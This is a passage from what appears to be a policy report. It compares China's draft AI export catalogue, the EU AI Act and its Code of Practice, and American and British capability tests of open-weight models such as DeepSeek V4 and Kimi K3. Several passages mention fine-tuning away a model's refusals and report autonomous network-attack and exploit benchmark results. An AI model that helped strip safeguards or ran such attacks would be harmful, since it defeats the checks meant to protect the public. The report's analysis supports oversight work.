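The ranking test is the vaguest. A note in the draft refers to public evaluations by leading testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. It lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume (how often users send the model requests), safety performance and training efficiency as criteria, and allows others. As ChinaTalk notes, rankings often disagree, and call volume could bring in weaker models because they are popular. Read literally, the note could also require a licence for a model because it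 ranked among the ten safest. The test applies at the time of export, so a model that needs a licence could stop needing one a few months later if ten better models had appeared.

Two further entries depend on a model's training data. Chinese regulators use the term "important data" for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and "core data" for a more sensitive category. The draft would restrict exports of models that companies train on important data and then offer as services, and would ban exports of models trained on core data. These rules would apply even if the data itself never leaves China, because the concern is that the weights may have absorbed some of it.

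That entry does not cover a model trained on important data if the data was lawfully available to the public. It also does not cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the model meets three further conditions described by Jincheng Tongda & Neal: the data did not substantially improve the model's usefulness for developing core technology in the field, the developer took security measures, and the outputs do not reproduce the data. The further conditions are needed because 0.1 per cent can be a lot of text. In a training set of 35 trillion tokens, it is 35 billion tokens, enough for a very large archive of technical documents. A model exempt from that entry can still need a licence under the core-technology entry.

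Other entries in the draft concern what a system does. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and adapting it to evade detection, if the technology meets set performance levels and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) used in such settings. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do, would require a licence if the AI exceeds certain benchmarks.

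### Publication, services and private transfer

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it supplies the model, because the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. MOFCOM explained the distinctions in answers that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The proposed treatment of a model under the core-technology entry is as follows.

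| How the developer supplies the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| As a hosted service, through an app, web page or programming interface | Not an export of model technology |
| As a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of model technology |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| By giving the weights to a foreign customer | Export, with a licence needed |
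| By publishing the weights | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| By weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The first row follows from the ministry's principle, because a foreign customer who sends questions to a computer in China receives answers but no weights. The second row is harder to explain, because a model on a phone in Berlin has left China and the ministry does not define "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to rely on that label alone, since sending out a compressed model and handing over the full weights carry different risks.

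China's proposed export controls would make it easier to publish weights to the whole world than to send them to one customer. America's abandoned Diffusion Rule had the same odd feature, but it exempted published weights completely. China would treat a new release as an export and approve it automatically. Global Times, a state newspaper, reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that such exports could "proceed upon registration". Officials would learn about a release through registration and could intervene at that step if they later tightened the procedure. As drafted, registration involves no announced test of the model.

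The controls exclude technology that is already public, which, as ChinaTalk notes, gives companies an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final. According to Akin, the exclusion applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones, whereas automatic licensing is available only for restricted technology. Once the catalogue took effect, a developer would therefore have no lawful way to publish a model trained on core data, but the controls would not apply if the weights were already public. The exclusion gives up little control that the government could have enforced, since nobody can recall published weights.

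### The registration duty already in force

The licensing rules are a draft, but a temporary registration duty has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for it in earlier revisions. A company must register before it

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad,
- authorises the use abroad of technology held in China,
- lets a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of such technology, or
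- exports it in some other way that MOFCOM specifies later.

Exports that had begun but were not complete on that date also count. The company gives its own name, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value, according to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

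These questions suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. However, the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group. DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently understood the registration duty to cover publishing a model. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that both had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

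If the report is accurate, registration delayed these companies by less than a week. The report comes from a single state outlet with an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, and IT之家's account does not name the models or describe any checks officials made on them. The report is evidence that the registration duty did not stop open releases in its first days.

The ministries took comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November. Articles by Jincheng Tongda & Neal (17 November) and Akin (20 November) still describe it as a proposal, but the first relies on documents published by 17 October and the second describes the comment deadline as still to come, so neither shows whether the ministries have since adopted the catalogue. Until they do, a company that publishes a 2-trillion-parameter model has to register but does not need a licence under the new entries.

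### Misuse, intellectual property and the ministry's evidence

MOFCOM gives safety as its reason for the AI entries. It told reporters that technology for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It said the technology could threaten China and humanity in the hands of non-state actors or other malicious groups, and that controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

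Other official and semi-official statements focus more on keeping valuable technology in China. A Global Times commentary, *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, says the catalogue protects the country's "economic and technological rights and interests". It objects that American investment rules have pushed Chinese start-ups to move abroad, and cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and took its team and technology to the United States.

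The registration rule on foreign control closely matches this concern. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects the new controls to give the authorities a firmer legal basis in similar cases, so that companies could not escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving their headquarters.

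ChinaTalk places the AI entries on large models, chip designs and computing clusters mainly under intellectual property, and those on training data, cyber capabilities and minority-language technology mainly under state security. It also warns against separating the two categories too sharply, quoting Xi's 2020 remark that "intellectual property protection weighs on national security".

The treatment of open release is a better guide to the purpose of the core-technology entry than the ministry's general statements. The draft treats publication, which makes the weights available to everyone, more lightly than a contract with one known company. If officials chiefly feared that criminals would misuse large models, they would have more reason to examine publication than the contract. The lighter treatment makes sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from quietly acquiring private know-how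 while Chinese developers keep winning users with open models. Officials may instead have judged that today's published models are not dangerous enough to hold back, but the ministry has not made that argument, and a ranking test that counts popularity and training efficiency would be a poor way to identify dangerous models.

The misuse rationale is convincing for the malicious-code entry, since the draft limits that entry to technology that can attack sensitive systems and offers no automatic licence. It is much less convincing for another prohibited entry, which according to Akin covers highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated media when used to manage risks from China's data crossing borders. People abroad could use such systems to detect fakes. Officials might fear that forgers would study a detector to learn how to evade it, but defenders everywhere face that risk, and most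 would still gain from sharing their detectors with trusted partners.

MOFCOM offered little evidence for any of this. In reply to a question about the effect on industry, it said that research institutes and industry bodies had carried out in-depth assessments beforehand and that major companies had given their views, but it gave no results. Its answers describe no incident in which someone misused a Chinese open model and no test of what one could do, and they do not explain why the threshold is 2 trillion parameters. MOFCOM did say that it had followed international practice, and its figure of 10^26 FLOP also appears in California's SB 53 and in the Diffusion Rule. The match shows that Chinese officials read American rules, but it is not independent evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

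## European Union: how open weights are treated, and one model under three sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's law and the Chinese draft. Its duties fall on whoever first supplies a model to the European market in the course of business, whether or not they charge for it. The supplier can be based anywhere, so a developer in Hangzhou or California can owe duties under the Act without having a European office. Posting weights for download counts as supplying them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give the Commission's non-binding reading of the Act, treat the company that uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts the file.

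### What the open-source exemption lifts

The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for regulators;
- to give companies that build on the model the information they need;
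- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used in training.

Article 54 also requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. The European Commission reasons that open models support research and economic growth, and that a provider is already being transparent when it publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The last two duties still apply because outsiders can learn little from the weights about the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

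The exemption waives the documentation in which a developer would record its test results. A regulator outside the EU therefore can't count on the AI Act to have produced a record of how a mid-sized open model performed in testing.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to buy a separate licence. Optional paid support is acceptable. The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One passage rules out any limit on use beyond attribution and redistribution terms, but a later one allows proportionate terms against uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later passage is more specific, so a developer could probably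 forbid weapons work in its licence and keep the exemption.

### Systemic-risk models

The exemption in Article 53 does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant effect on the European market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The exemption is based on transparency, which does not establish whether such a risk is acceptable. Even when outsiders can inspect published weights, someone still has to test whether the model could help an attacker.

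Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists the additional duties, which come from Article 55. The provider must

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- protect the model adequately against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of open-source models with systemic risk owe additional duties too.

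The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training starts. It may argue that its model is nevertheless not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rebut the presumption by citing the model's safeguards. That rule suits open weights, because users can remove a model's refusals and keep its abilities.

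The standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, so the provider of a new open model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP but trails well behind the frontier can reasonably argue that it should be removed from the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

### Which models cross 10^25 FLOP

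The estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D, with N for active parameters and D for training tokens, shows how the threshold divides familiar open models. The factor is six because each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its 405 billion parameters and had 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimates are

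DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of the European threshold, and Llama is at almost four times that level. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, and an error of that size would not move either model across the threshold.

The guidelines use a model's total parameters in the formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Someone who put all 671 billion into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3 had taken more compute than Llama.

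The Commission's counting rules also favour distillation. A provider must count the compute it uses for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data it throws away. It need not count the compute used to train the larger model whose outputs it copies. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on answers from one trained with 5 × 10^25. It counts only its own training and the compute used to produce the answers, so it may well stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate the smaller model, but only if it notices that the model is unusually capable.

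DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 reached the market before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models that came out after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start.

### Companies that modify a downloaded model

A European company that fine-tunes a downloaded model could become the provider of a new one. The European Commission thinks this should happen only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

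Few companies will come near that compute threshold. Compute is proportional to the number of training tokens when the model stays the same size, so a company retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 5.2 trillion tokens to cross it, a third of what Meta used. Removing the model's refusals might take 10 million tokens (an assumed figure), about 500,000 times fewer. That modification could change the risk more than any other, but it would fall far below the threshold.

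The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes systemic risk and makes whoever removed them a provider. It would first have to identify that person, who may have posted the altered file anonymously. In practice, the original developer has to plan for such changes. The guidelines say that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk, which suggests that the Commission expects providers to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

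If a developer does not disclose how much compute it used and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it is not. For a model like DeepSeek-V3 but with undisclosed training data, the lower threshold corresponds to only 150 billion tokens of further training, compared with 4.9 trillion if the modifier knew the original compute. A foreign developer's non-disclosure can therefore bring a European start-up under the Act after about 33 times less further training.

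A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data under Article 53. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the new model.

### Evidence the Code of Practice accepts

The AI Act does not prescribe particular tests, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety and security chapter that sets out a voluntary way to meet the Act's Article 55 duties. A company that signs must assess four risks for every systemic-risk model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It completes a full assessment before the model reaches the market and sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that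 supervises these models.

The Code sets demanding standards for how companies test. Evaluators must try to draw out a model's full abilities, using methods at least as good as those of the people who might misuse it, which can include fine-tuning. They should normally have at least 20 business days and access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Their results must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. As well as running its own tests, the company must bring in qualified outside evaluators. If it searches early and finds none, it may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

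A company may also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not raise any materially different risk scenario. The reference model must have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify even if nobody has assessed it, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also know the reference model in detail, including its weights. Another company's model is likely to meet that condition only if it is open, and even then it may come with too little information about its training.

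This comparison resembles the marginal-risk test. Unlike California's SB 53, the Code lets another AI model serve as the benchmark. This avoids repeating expensive tests on a model that adds nothing new, but it protects less against risk that builds up over successive releases.

Samwald and colleagues write that safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks and suit the way the company distributes the model. A filter on a hosted service would therefore not be enough for downloadable weights. The company may release the model in stages and hold the weights back at first, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although for open weights only a decision made before release is fully effective.

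A signatory's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when it publishes them. The duty also doesn't apply to any model less capable than one that anyone can download, since there is little point in guarding a weaker model from a thief who could download a stronger one. But this lets an open-weight release in China reduce the security a signatory must provide for its closed models in Europe, without any European decision.

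Under the Code, each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, so two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions about release. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, whereas NTIA, facing a similar shortage of evidence in 2024, advised against restrictions for the time being.

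### Whether an American or Chinese test report would count

The Code does not require evaluators to be European. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company they assess, and free from its control in reaching their conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk, experience with evaluations and good information security. An American or Chinese laboratory could meet these conditions. The Code does not require evaluators to be independent of governments, so a tester run by one state could qualify to assess a company from a rival state.

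A company could probably use a foreign report to meet the outside-evaluation requirement if the report covered the right model and risks, followed the Code's testing rules and was ready before release. Signatories do not have to repeat earlier assessments that remain appropriate. But the company would still have to run its own tests, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and explain why it considered the risk acceptable.

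Timing is a problem for reports by foreign governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the Commerce Department, can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model without asking the developer, but if it starts only when the weights are public, its report will come too late for the developer's pre-release assessment. The report could still help the developer update that assessment or show that an earlier judgement was wrong. The Code also directs companies to consider relevant information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose.

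A Chinese security assessment under the 2023 content rules would be much less useful, because it was designed mainly to check a hosted service for prohibited content, not to test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. A report that tested the weights directly for the Code's four risks would be more useful, even if it came from the same laboratory.

Secrecy could also weaken a foreign report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security laws require redactions. American or Chinese law might therefore keep the most sensitive results, such as those on biological weapons, from the regulator that needs them.

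The Code addresses differences between populations only in general terms. Its list of sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors and the vulnerability of the environment a model might affect. Evaluators can show that results apply outside the test by documenting how it differs from real conditions. However, the Code has no procedure, such as Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, for adjusting the results of an American trial to Europe's mix of attackers. A capability test on the published weights therefore fits the Code more easily than a foreign trial with human participants.

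These rules bind only signatories. A company that has not signed can prove compliance by other adequate means, and the European Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. It could offer a foreign report as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would have to judge such reports case by case.

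### Who has signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI were not listed. TechInformed had noted that the first list included no company based in China.

Meta has not signed either. It said when the Code appeared that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Some signatories, including Mistral and OpenAI, do publish weights. But most of the companies whose open models have caused concern in Washington, from Llama to Kimi K3, have not promised to follow the Code. The AI Act still binds them, but the Commission has to ask them for evidence that signatories have agreed to supply.

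### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office handles general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

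The office is small for this work. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 29 August, when it sent two sets of binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published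 detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Open-source providers must publish these summaries too, so some of those companies may publish open weights.

Public reports up to early October 2026 show no enforcement action against a named Chinese developer, or against any named provider over an open-weight model. The recipients of the August requests for information are secret, so they may include Chinese companies. Such a request is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

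Before the Commission's AI Act enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, although Virkkunen promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

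These powers would work differently for open weights than for a hosted service. The Commission could fine a Chinese developer but might struggle to collect if the company had no assets in Europe. A recall would reach little beyond European cloud services and the main download sites. The power to test models is more promising, since the AI Office can evaluate published weights without the developer's cooperation. The Office would still need the developer to explain how it trained the model and what it did to reduce the risks.

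### The same models under American, Chinese and European rules

Kimi K3 shows why a model's classification in one jurisdiction is a poor guide to its classification in another. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets China's proposed size test however much compute Moonshot used. Whether it crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how many parameters are active and how much data it was trained on. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), it would cross that threshold with more than about 56 billion active parameters, only 2 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Chinese training runs suggests that Kimi K3 used well under 10^26 FLOP.

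| Rule and status | Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption: in force | More than 10^25 FLOP | Below | Above | Depends on active parameters and data |
| California's SB 53: in force | More than 10^26 FLOP | Below | Below | Probably below |
| US Diffusion Rule: rescinded, never enforced | More than 10^26 FLOP, closed weights only | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
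| China's export catalogue: draft, with a temporary registration duty in force | At least 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a top-ten ranking | Below on compute and size | Outside its scope, as a model exported from the US | Meets the size test |

The Chinese entry for K3 needs a qualification because Moonshot has already published the weights, and the draft excludes public technology from the controls. The size test would matter for an unreleased successor of the same size.

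The rules also require different things of the models they cover. Suppose Alibaba publishes a new model the size of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Before offering the download in Europe, Alibaba would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative and assess the model's systemic risks. SB 53 would require nothing for this model, because its training compute is below 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese draft would license the release automatically. Only the European assessment would produce evidence about misuse, and the AI Office must keep confidential information from it secret, so officials in Washington or Beijing might see only a published summary.

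The thresholds also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone who downloads a model can count its total parameters and can usually work out from the architecture how many are active, but the file does not show how many tokens the developer used in training. A foreign regulator can therefore apply China's size test to an open-weight model without the developer's help, but usually needs the developer's figures, or a good estimate, to apply the European or Californian test.

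## Capability tests: do results measured in one country hold in another?

American, British and Chinese laboratories have all tested Chinese open-weight models. The laboratories can all download the same files, but they choose different tasks, tools and comparison models, so they disagree about how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

People base policy on that estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. The comparison with the frontier matters in China too. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for an open model well below the closed frontier, standardised tests for one that matches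 it, and outside audits for one that exceeds it.

### How CAISI combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). Averaging the nine percentage scores would give an extra correct answer on an easy test the same weight as one on a hard test, and would make it hard to compare models that have not taken all the same tests.

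CAISI instead uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θ_i, task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The fitting procedure adjusts all the estimates until they match the recorded results as well as possible. Only the differences between the estimates matter, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities of success unchanged.

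CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by ten. A lead of d points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400), so a 200-point lead multiplies them by 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of about 200 points means that Opus 4.6 should have about 3.2 times V4's odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 26 per cent of the time on a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Its 460-point lead over V4 means about 14 times the odds.

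CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, which gives each model a single ability score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking gets a number somewhere in between. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* provides some support for such summaries. It analyses 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicts a model's performance from 1 to 3 per cent of the questions, which would be hard if each question measured something different. But Ai2, an American research institute, found that even one benchmark can mix several abilities. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, depended more on general reasoning than on safety.

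### The tasks behind DeepSeek's eight months

CAISI estimated that V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months, because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that much earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Judging by CAISI's scores, both assessments could be honest.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
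|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
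| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Nearly all of its deficit came from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each field equal weight and splits it equally among the field's benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) therefore count for 20 per cent each and PortBench for 10 per cent, so the three tests on which V4 did badly carry half the weight of these nine results.

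Outsiders cannot easily check results on those three tests. The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish its semi-private tasks. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and had not published a detailed description of it when it released the V4 results. CAISI also assembled CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking exercises on an Arizona State University platform, and estimated V4's score from only some of the samples.

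The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's private tests put V4 lower than DeepSeek's report does, and says the agency probably has a political agenda. It also compares CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, with an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap. The suspicion of a political agenda has some basis, because the White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the agency describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

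In response to the charge of selective testing, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. The advance commitment means CAISI could not have dropped tests on which V4 did well, but it does not show that the original set was neutral. On the other hand, a developer cannot easily train a model on questions it has never seen, and DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report.

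CAISI's earlier work supports its view of the gap in cybersecurity. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93.1 per cent on SMT 2025, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that Chinese researchers also use, it scored 40 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5. The use of private tasks therefore cannot fully explain why Chinese models look weaker at hacking. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 results have less independent support.

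CAISI ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, so it measured the model as published. A government worried about attackers who fine-tune the weights should treat V4's scores as a minimum.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights.

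One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Early stages include reaching the flawed code and making it crash. The final stage is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. This result does not rule out that Kimi K3 can do it, because a model with a 7 per cent chance on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

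The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average step reached can also mislead. As TechInformed explains, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the work.

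The test network was an easy target. It had no defenders or defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that, under those conditions, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. A French regulator could accept the score as a measure of the model's capability and still need to find out how many French companies are as poorly defended as the test network.

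Kimi K3's aggregate cyber score is less certain than those of other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and ExploitBench covers only a small part of hacking because it is built on one piece of browser software.

The institutes tested the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. This allows a fair comparison of ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download, is therefore a better baseline for judging the marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3's weights. Against that baseline, the release moved the best freely available model from step 11 to step 17, and from 24 to 32 per cent on ExploitBench.

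### Four months or eight

UK AISI estimates the Chinese lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and Epoch AI estimates the general lag at about four. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, citing the Financial Times, reports that UK AISI had put the lag at six to ten months during 2025 and saw it shrink to about four in some cases by July 2026. The Center for a New American Security estimated 3 to 12 months, according to a summary in the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). President Trump told reporters in September that the American lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In May, the US government's testing body had estimated the lead at eight months.

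A lag in months is a gap in ability divided by the speed at which the frontier moves:

lag = gap in points ÷ points gained by the frontier each month

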